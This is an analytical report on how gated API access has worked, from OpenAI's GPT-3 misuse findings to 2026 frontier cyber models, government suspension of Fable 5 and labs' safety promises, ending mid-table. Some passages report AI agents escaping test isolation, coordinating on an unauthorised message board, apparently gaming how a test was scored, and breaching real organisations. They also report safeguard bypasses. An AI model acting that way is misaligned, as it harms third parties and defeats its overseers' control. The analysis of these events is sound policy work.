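### The misuse OpenAI found

OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (3 March 2022) that it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, often for purposes it had not prepared for.

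OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, and had also worried about people writing malware with Codex, its model for computer code. It designed its guidelines and detection systems around these risks. The misuse it then encountered included spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be.

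OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could generate at a time, but this safeguard turned out to be aimed at the wrong thing. OpenAI had set the limits because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It later studied longer outputs in a pilot and found that the limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. By 2022 it thought the greater risk might come from short pieces of text that amplify misleading content or draw attention to it.

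This is the best evidence for Shevlane's claim that an API lets a lab learn from experience. OpenAI could run a pilot, discover that a rule was nearly useless and change it. If it had published the weights, it might never have found out that medical spam was a bigger problem than it expected.

The figure of "hundreds" is much weaker evidence of how well the gate worked. OpenAI did not define "actor", give the period covered, or estimate how many actors it had missed. If 300 out of 30,000 developers had misused the model, the rate would be 1%, but that would count a developer who sent a few offensive prompts the same as one who ran a spam business for a year. OpenAI named no influence operation in the post. The controls may have deterred propagandists, or propagandists may have had cheaper methods and not needed GPT-3. They may also have escaped notice, since a competent propagandist's requests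 can look like ordinary copywriting. OpenAI itself asked what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect.

OpenAI also admitted that it had been slower to deal with misuse where it had no clear policy. It said it had first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, not a product, and so had filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. That fits Latitude's discovery of unsafe data in the base model. The gate partly made up for this filtering decision, which OpenAI had made before it had any customers.

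### What researchers could and could not study

Restricting access to prevent abuse can also shut out people who look for a model's faults, but the API did better on this count than its critics expected. Shevlane lists studies that outsiders did through it, including one that found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3's output and another that measured how well it solved school mathematics problems. Two Oxford researchers and a colleague at OpenAI built TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Customers also found abilities that the lab had missed. Cameron, the OpenAI employee, told Shevlane that users got much better computer code out of GPT-3 than the company's own researchers had, because they wrote better prompts.

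Outsiders could test what the model did but had trouble finding out why. Connor Leahy's group trained small classifiers on the internal activity of its own GPT-style models to find which layers held information about whether a text was rude or funny. The classifiers performed better at deeper layers, then much worse at the last one. Nobody could have done this through OpenAI's API, which gave no access to the intermediate layers. Outsiders also couldn't compare versions of GPT-3 from different points in its training, as other researchers did with a chess program to see when it learned the value of each piece.

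Because OpenAI kept the training data secret, outsiders could not confirm the result that had impressed people in its paper, that GPT-3 could do tasks it had not trained on. A language researcher whom Shevlane calls Jan pointed out that the answers might have been somewhere in the training text. Shevlane suggests that a lab could let researchers search the data without downloading it.

Money and quotas also limited what people could do. One academic told Shevlane about a student who had to ration her experiments on the largest model until her monthly allowance reset. But a university group with free access became OpenAI's third-biggest customer for a couple of weeks, and OpenAI had to tell the group how much its experiments were costing.

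Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, later studied the same problem across the field by reviewing what access published papers had relied on and interviewing researchers. Many current tests of a model's abilities and safety only required sending prompts and reading the replies, but research into how a model works usually required inspecting and changing its internals. Some interviewees had dropped whole lines of research for lack of access, so counting published papers understates how much research limited access prevented.

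Shevlane thinks OpenAI missed its best opportunity by not publishing an analysis of all the applications it knew people were building. It could have reported, for example, what share of queries came from customer service and what share from lawyers searching documents. Without such figures, researchers had to start from the fact that GPT-3 produces text and work out what harm text could do. Shevlane notes that when a well-known survey of language-model risks marked a risk as "observed", this usually meant that somebody had seen the behaviour in an experiment, not the harm in society. Such research could show that GPT-3 was capable of writing propaganda, but not whether OpenAI's controls were stopping anyone from using it for that purpose.

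### How long the compute moat held

The table gives the main open alternatives to GPT-3 and counts the months from June 2020, when OpenAI launched the API.

| Model | Parameters | Release | Months | Who could have the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (EleutherAI) | 6 billion | June 2021 | 12 | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | 20 billion | February 2022 | 20 | Anyone |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | 175 billion | May 2022 | 23 | Approved researchers, for non-commercial use |
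| BLOOM (BigScience) | 176 billion | July 2022 | 25 | Anyone who accepted a licence with a list of forbidden uses |

The moat around the full-size model therefore lasted about two years, twice as long as Cameron had predicted. But the effective delay depended on what someone needed the model for. Researchers who wanted to look inside a model of GPT-3's size could apply to Meta after 23 months. Spammers may have needed only GPT-J, which was available after 12 months, because an advertisement for a fake remedy doesn't require the best available prose.

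As with EleutherAI's models, many people lacked the hardware to run BLOOM. Its licence prohibited harmful uses much as OpenAI's guidelines did, but BigScience could not see what people did with their copies or take them back.

Other companies' decisions also affected how long OpenAI's lead lasted. Jack Clark, who had led policy at OpenAI, complained in March 2021 that Google was publishing AI principles while giving EleutherAI free computing time. He thought this let Google help release a risky class of model while it "sidestep[ped] accountability". An EleutherAI member replied that the person who ran Google's scheme knew exactly what the group was doing. Whatever Google's motives, a supplier of chips could shorten OpenAI's lead without announcing a decision about release.

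Robin, the OpenAI policy employee, listed ways to keep customers once good open models appeared, such as faster service, fresher data and newer versions of the model. These would help OpenAI commercially and keep people who wanted the best product subject to its rules, but they would not keep the people the rules were meant to stop.

The API failed to hold back the GPT-3 paper's main finding, that larger models work better, and probably helped to spread it. Shevlane observes that it undermined OpenAI's attempt to play GPT-3 down, because everyone could now see what the model could do. Huawei described its own large model in April 2021, and that October Microsoft and NVIDIA announced one with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. Rivals might have built such models anyway. But Shevlane also estimates that OpenAI reached this level of ability perhaps a year or two ahead of the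 trend, mainly by spending more than others would. The two years of control that the moat provided must be weighed against how much earlier OpenAI had created the problem.

### The opening of November 2021

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list. Developers in supported countries, of which Shevlane counted 152 a few months later, could now sign up and begin at once. China and Russia were not among them. OpenAI said that "safety progress" had made the change possible, and it pointed to the following:

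- a series of "Instruct" models that were better at following instructions
- special versions of the service for answering questions more truthfully, to which a developer could supply documents for the model to rely on
- a free content filter for developers, with more specific filters under test
- its review of applications before launch, and its monitoring for misuse afterwards

OpenAI also updated its content rules, which prohibited hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware. It said it banned adult content because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material, and that it hoped to relax the ban as the system improved. Making permission depend on how well a safeguard works is a sensible principle. Applying it to the opening as a whole would require knowing how well the other safeguards worked,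 but OpenAI described them without giving results.

Some outside research pointed the other way. VentureBeat's report on the opening mentioned a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies that had found GPT-3 could write text capable of radicalising people into far-right extremism. Researchers at Georgetown University had used it to produce false news stories, slanted rewrites of articles and misleading tweets. These studies tested what the model could do when someone with access set out to misuse it. They showed that filters and monitoring were needed, but not that many people were misusing the model.

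### What the InstructGPT results support

The first item on OpenAI's list has the most evidence behind it. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the Instruct models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), usually called the InstructGPT paper. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample prompts, mostly from API customers. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and the team trained a second model on the rankings to predict which answers people would like. Finally, the team adjusted GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly.

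They compared the result with the original GPT-3:

| Quality | Result for InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Preference | Contractors preferred its answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt to help it |
| Truthfulness | It gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often; in tasks based on a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3 |
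| Toxicity | It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but had no clear advantage without that request |
| Bias | It did no better overall on two standard tests of social bias |

Contractors even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. This was a large improvement for ordinary customers. A developer summarising documents would get about half as many invented facts, and a customer who asked for a polite reply would get one more often. These gains also made an accidental scandal less likely.

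The InstructGPT models did much less about deliberate misuse, because a model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The researchers acknowledged that in most cases the model would do what the user asked even if this could cause harm in the real world. The spammers and fantasists whom OpenAI was catching were giving instructions of this kind. So although better obedience was likely to satisfy customers, it was a poor reason to stop vetting them.

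Another difficulty is that OpenAI announced these results in late January 2022, about ten weeks after the opening, and published the paper in March. Customers could already try the Instruct models in November, so they didn't have to take the improvement entirely on trust. But outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's claim of safety progress against the paper's tests of toxicity or bias until after the decision had been made. The TruthfulQA study, by contrast, had been public since September. The best model it tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

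### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not give a rate of misuse, such as violations per million requests, in either the November announcement or the March post. In March it wrote that it was still exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. It had some internal numbers, since it reported that output limits had little effect on violations, but readers could not tell whether violations were rare or happened daily in every application.

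OpenAI also gave no error rates for its filter. A filter can let forbidden text through or block harmless text, and AI Dungeon's players had seen how serious the second problem could be with a rushed filter. Error rates would have helped developers decide how much to rely on the tool. Publishing a single overall rate might have helped abusers a little, but they could not have learned from it how to get past the filter.

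OpenAI also didn't say what level of misuse or filter accuracy it had required before dropping the waitlist, or what result would have made it wait. Without a standard set in advance, almost any improvement can count as progress. It mentioned no outside body that had tested the safeguards before the opening. In March it described work with external experts on influence operations, which helped it understand the threat but was not a check on the decision.

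OpenAI had honest reasons for some of this. It wrote that single outputs are hard to classify reliably and that their effect on society is even harder to measure. It had found that academic benchmarks often did not reflect the misuse it saw in practice, and its own studies had often raised more questions than they answered. OpenAI could not have published a precise estimate of harm, but it could have published rough counts and explained their weaknesses, as researchers do when their data are poor.

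Commercial motives could also explain the opening. OpenAI had applicants on its waiting list who could have become paying customers, Microsoft had just launched its own GPT-3 service for businesses, and AI21 was selling access to a rival model. This doesn't prove that OpenAI used safety as an excuse, because better safeguards and the wish to sell would both lead to the same decision. An outsider could have told the two explanations apart only if OpenAI had said beforehand what evidence would keep the list in place.

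### What review remained

Removing the waitlist may not have reduced safety much by itself. Porr had shown within weeks that someone could get around it through a friend. The list had also delayed honest researchers, who no longer had to apply after November. OpenAI kept production review after the opening. Its announcement listed the review among the safeguards, and Shevlane confirms that developers still needed approval.

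OpenAI required approval only for applications with users of their own, which left a gap. Anyone who wanted GPT-3's text for personal use or research just had to sign up, and that included a marketer who planned to generate fake customer reviews and post them by hand. With the waiting list gone, OpenAI could stop the marketer only through quotas, filters and monitoring, and it had published no success rate for these safeguards. OpenAI said in its March post that it ended the list after gaining confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. This is a more relevant reason than better instruction-following, but OpenAI offered no figures to support it.

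Developers had to wait for approval for almost another year, until October 2022. In November, according to the change log of its usage policies, OpenAI also stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

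## Does gated access still contain the risks of frontier models?

OpenAI had stopped approving GPT-3 applications one by one, but by 2026 the leading labs were vetting customers again, mainly because their models had become good at breaking into computers. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic let about 50 organisations use the model to repair their software and said it did not plan to release it to the public.

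A gate like this contains the risk only under three conditions. People must not be able to get an equally capable model without passing a gate. The lab must be able to tell dangerous users and requests from harmless ones. And the danger must come from outsiders, because a gate doesn't restrict the lab's own use of the model. This last condition hardly mattered for GPT-3, which could only produce text, but it matters more for newer models, which can act as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools.

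### How soon people can download an equivalent

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day up to 28 May, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest index and found the last date when the leading model at the time was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the index, Epoch recalculated it many times from resampled benchmark scores. It treated the open model as level with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

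That test is lenient, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, could pass the lenient test against Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, but it fails the strict one. Kimi scored 151.6 and Gemini scored 153.5, with margins of error that overlap widely. Kimi did score higher than GPT-5 from August 2025, which scored 150.0.

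Both figures may be too low. Epoch acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Epoch's index also leaves out models with too few public scores, and labs don't always release their best models, so the index may miss the models that gated access protects. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private benchmarks and estimated that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch's four-month gap nearly eight months. This is presented as an estimate rather than a proven result, and some of the extra gap may come from outside companies hosting the open models badly.

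A model's general ability may also be a poor guide to its ability to hack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared open and closed models on cyber tasks alone. Its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

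The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills, at levels from novice to expert. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and, AISI estimates, would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a little under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so the results don't show what either model could do to a well-protected company.

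The open models were cheap to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. The open models' safeguards also barely hindered AISI.

Later results don't suggest the gap in cyber ability is about to close. In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), found that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, performed significantly below the newest frontier models, although The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it beat GLM-5.2. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months on a separate cyber index, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their two figures don't establish a trend.

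Gating a model with strong cyber abilities therefore delays wider access to those abilities by roughly four to seven months, compared with about two years for GPT-3. Counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, that period would end between August and November 2026. The delay could well be longer, because AISI warns that its results don't predict when open models will match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview made. But a closed rival with looser access rules can shorten the delay as much as an open one can. AISI saw a jump of similar importance in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which, according to Epoch's data, OpenAI was selling through its API by 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement.

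AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, so its value depends on how they use it. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users have installed the repair, and attackers can learn about the flaw from the repair. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The months of delay from gated access are therefore much less useful if companies are slow to send out their repairs.

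### Who got in and what the public got

Anthropic had discussed Mythos Preview with US officials, but it decided itself which organisations could use the model. It chose the launch partners, which included Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and added more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Some of them used the model through Amazon's cloud service, where Amazon contacted the organisations on an approved list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

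Over the following months Anthropic widened access, except when the US government intervened:

| Date in 2026 | Restricted model | Public model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview, for about 50 organisations | None |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | None |
| 9 June | Mythos 5, for a small number of partners | Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Nobody has access | Nobody has access |
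| 26 June | Mythos 5, for US organisations approved by the government | Nobody has access |
| 1 July | As before, with more partners under discussion | Fable 5, with a stricter filter |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1, for vetted partners | Fable 5.1 |
| 6 October | Three levels of access, for which security teams can apply | No change |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave Fable 5, the public version, stronger safeguards. The most important are classifiers that check conversations as they happen. If a request looks like an attempt to attack a computer system, a classifier blocks it and an older, less capable model replies instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many requests that are probably harmless, such as some ordinary debugging, so that a person who gets slightly past the filter will usually still be far from anything dangerous. Anthropic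 calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of abuse.

Anthropic's classifiers separate harmful from harmless uses more finely than OpenAI's production review did, because they judge every request and not just each application. The safeguards can have little effect on harmless work, at least on some tests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the restricted model as of November 2026, reports that it scored 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, compared with 74.6% for the public version. The page attributes the difference to the safeguards intervening. It gives cyber scores only for the restricted version, so outsiders can't use it to check how much hacking ability the safeguards remove from the public version.

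Security professionals need some of the abilities that the classifiers block. They can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which had one level of access until October and now has three, with looser filters for those who qualify. By November Anthropic had a similar programme for life scientists. Anthropic charged the same price per token (the unit of text by which labs bill) for the restricted model as for the public one, so it earned no premium by admitting more people to the restricted model.

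OpenAI followed a similar course with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its safety framework, which ties dangerous abilities to promised safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Two days later OpenAI began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations, and said that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get it over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to widen access to them through a programme called Daybreak. Google also restricted initial access when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces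 Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Within six months, three of the largest labs had launched a leading model with restricted access.

These labs now have a say in who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. A firm that Anthropic turns down may have to protect its customers with a weaker tool than its competitor has. Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it admitted in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). There may be good security reasons for that, since a list would show attackers where to look, but withholding the names also prevents outsiders from judging whether the lab chose fairly.

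The vetting didn't keep everyone else out. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it and had been using it regularly for two weeks. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating access through an outside vendor's systems. Bloomberg's source said the group hadn't used the model for hacking, and SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

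Liam Porr also got round the vetting for GPT-3, but a vetting failure has worse consequences with a model that can find flaws in every major operating system. Vetting 50 organisations involves far more than 50 decisions, because the lab must also trust their staff, their contractors and its own suppliers. Adding 150 organisations makes the problem larger, although each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

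It is also hard to tell how much the timing of wider access depended on safety. In April Anthropic wrote that it needed better safeguards before it could offer such a model widely, and that it planned to try them first on a less dangerous one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that the public version arrived less than three months (nine weeks) after the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. Still, it widened access before open-weight models would have forced it to, by either estimate of their lag.

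### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic switched Fable 5 off three days after its launch. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order used export controls, which are rules that limit which technology foreigners may have. It didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

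The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

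Anthropic thought the reaction was out of proportion. It tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that several could identify the same flaws and all could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic said that applying the same standard generally, and halting products over bypasses this narrow, would stop nearly all new releases by frontier labs. Its account should be read with some caution, because it ran the tests itself and badly wanted its product back. But anyone with access to the older models could repeat the tests, so a false claim would be risky.

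The government's complaint was partly about Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company had destroyed trust by responding recklessly to the problem and being unwilling to address the administration's concerns. This is compatible with Anthropic's claim that the flaws were minor, since a company can respond badly to a small problem. The two sides were already on poor terms. *Fable's return and fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to provide a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That history makes it hard to tell how far the order was based on the technical evidence.

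On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

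It is unclear what had changed, because the order concerned foreign nationals but the fix was a filter that treats all users alike. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that nobody had explained how Anthropic had met the Commerce Department's concern about foreign nationals' access. DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reported that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

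The episode supports Shevlane's claim that governments can regulate AI more easily when labs keep their models behind an API. The US government sent one letter, and users worldwide lost access to a model the same day. DeepLearning.AI's article calls this the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model.

It also exposed a limit of gated access. Anthropic could judge whether a request looked like hacking, but it couldn't tell a French customer from an American one, as the government's rule required. The resulting ban affected the defenders whom Project Glasswing was meant to help. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration in both the cybersecurity and tech industries. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law, with clear and fair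 rules based on technical facts. The June order met few of those conditions, though Anthropic is not a neutral judge of the procedure, since it had just lost its main product.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to measure how bad a bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with four parts:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
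- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers' technique would score low on the scale's first two criteria, because other models could do the same things and it got past the safeguards for only one narrow kind of task. A bypass that allowed a wide range of attacks would score high on the second, and no one had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June. Anthropic expects someone to find one for some model eventually, because it doubts that any lab can make its safeguards perfect. The companies drafting the scale sell or host AI models, so they have some interest in a scale that makes most bypasses look minor. Even so, a shared scale would have given the government something to cite in June besides its own judgement.

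In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after a request from the US government, Axios reported. The developer of Mythos Preview had set its own terms for access when it announced the model in April, but by the end of June officials were helping to decide who could use both companies' newest models, case by case and without published criteria.

### When the lab is the user

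A release gate takes effect late in a model's development. Before the April announcement, Anthropic had spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in other people's software. Rules about release don't cover this kind of internal deployment. Labs also test models with their safeguards off to learn what the models could do if the safeguards failed. Anthropic published scores from such tests for Opus 5.5. So the people working with the most dangerous version of a model are usually the lab's own staff.

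In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, whose website hosts many of the world's open-weight models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

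METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought that the agents had mainly been trying to work out how the test was scored, and that stealing the answers was a lesser aim. If so, they attacked a real company while pursuing a goal the test had given them, and the attack could happen without anyone wanting it.

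OpenAI's controls on customers could not have prevented this attack, because it involved no malicious customer, stolen weights or trick to get past a filter on a public product. The same test could still have gone wrong if OpenAI had kept the model from the public for another year. Delay might add to the danger if the lab spends the extra months running more tests without proper isolation.

The timing of the July attack also casts doubt on the idea that a lab can watch everything its model does, which had been OpenAI's main advantage over a public regulator with GPT-3. OpenAI did not realise its own agents were responsible until a week after they finished the attack and four days after the victim went public. Monitoring helps only if somebody also monitors the lab's own tests and knows what to look for.

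Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a third model that it used internally had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly, so the models could reach real systems. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Mythos 5 was too risky for public release and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners, but it still reached outside organisations through the lab's own testing.

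In September OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. The public knows about most of these cases because the labs chose to report them, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of how many incidents took place. A lab that looks harder for incidents will find more of them, and may appear more careless as a result.

Keeping the weights on its own servers did help OpenAI contain the agents once it knew they were its own. That is a good reason to restrict a model's weights, but the lab's tests and its own use of the model would also need checks, well before anyone considers a release.

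The June export controls did apply inside a lab, since they covered Anthropic's foreign employees. But they restricted staff by nationality, so an American engineer could still have run the same badly isolated test.

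## Do AI labs keep their safety promises?

In June 2026 the US government could decide who used Anthropic's models, but safety during a lab's own testing still depended mostly on the lab's promises. The leading labs have made many such promises, some to governments and some in their own policies. On the public record, they have mostly kept the ones that were easy to keep, and they weakened the most demanding one before they had to meet it. In 2026 they also stopped some valuable work, though usually after something had gone wrong.

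Suppose a lab promises to stop training if a model becomes able to help build a biological weapon before adequate safeguards are ready. If that happens, the lab keeps its promise by stopping and breaks it by continuing while the promise is still in force. The lab can also rewrite the promise before the model gets that far. A rewrite can be honest, since some promises turn out to be bad ideas, but people who were counting on the old wording end up no better protected than if the lab had broken the promise, except that they had some warning.

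### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, and reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The White House set no penalty for breaking these promises and no procedure for checking whether companies kept them.

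In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the original wording of the commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

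OpenAI scored highest with 25 out of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, and the average across all 16 companies was 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier labs, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten averaged 40.7%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 getting zero. (The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% matches its own company scores.) The low scores are worrying because a company can't use its API to control access to a model once someone has stolen the weights. But some of the 11 hardly develop models, and Meta published the weights of its main ones, so these companies had less to protect.

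The companies scored highest on marking audio and images, at 92.2%, partly because those that made no such models got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would do anyway to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, by letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

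A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. The companies had promised to publish information for just one of the eight commitments, so a lab with excellent security that sensibly kept the details private would score zero for protecting its model weights. High scores can overstate what a company has done, because Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own accounts and left out leaks, journalism and outside tests. They also gave credit for any constructive step, so Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

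The 53.3% is therefore roughly the share of promises for which companies had published evidence, not the share they kept, and some of that evidence may describe things they would have done without any commitment. Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilling them, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months. Both steps would have taken little effort in 2023. Six companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, which is too recent to score.

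### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies, many of them the same ones, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. This promise was easier to check because each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set out the level at which the company considered a risk intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

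Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before or around the opening of the French summit, and xAI posted a draft. By then, about ten of the sixteen had published a framework or a draft. The French lab Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) had not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai still had no published framework more than a year later, and advised Mistral to publish a full one.

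Companies that missed the deadline broke their promise, and these are among the clearest broken promises on record, mainly because the commitment was so precise. But the commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline, and a company could meet it with a weak document. The Index's reviewers complained that xAI, which did publish a framework, had no procedure linking a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about release.

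### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on their broader conduct. The Institute collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
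|---|---|---|---|---|
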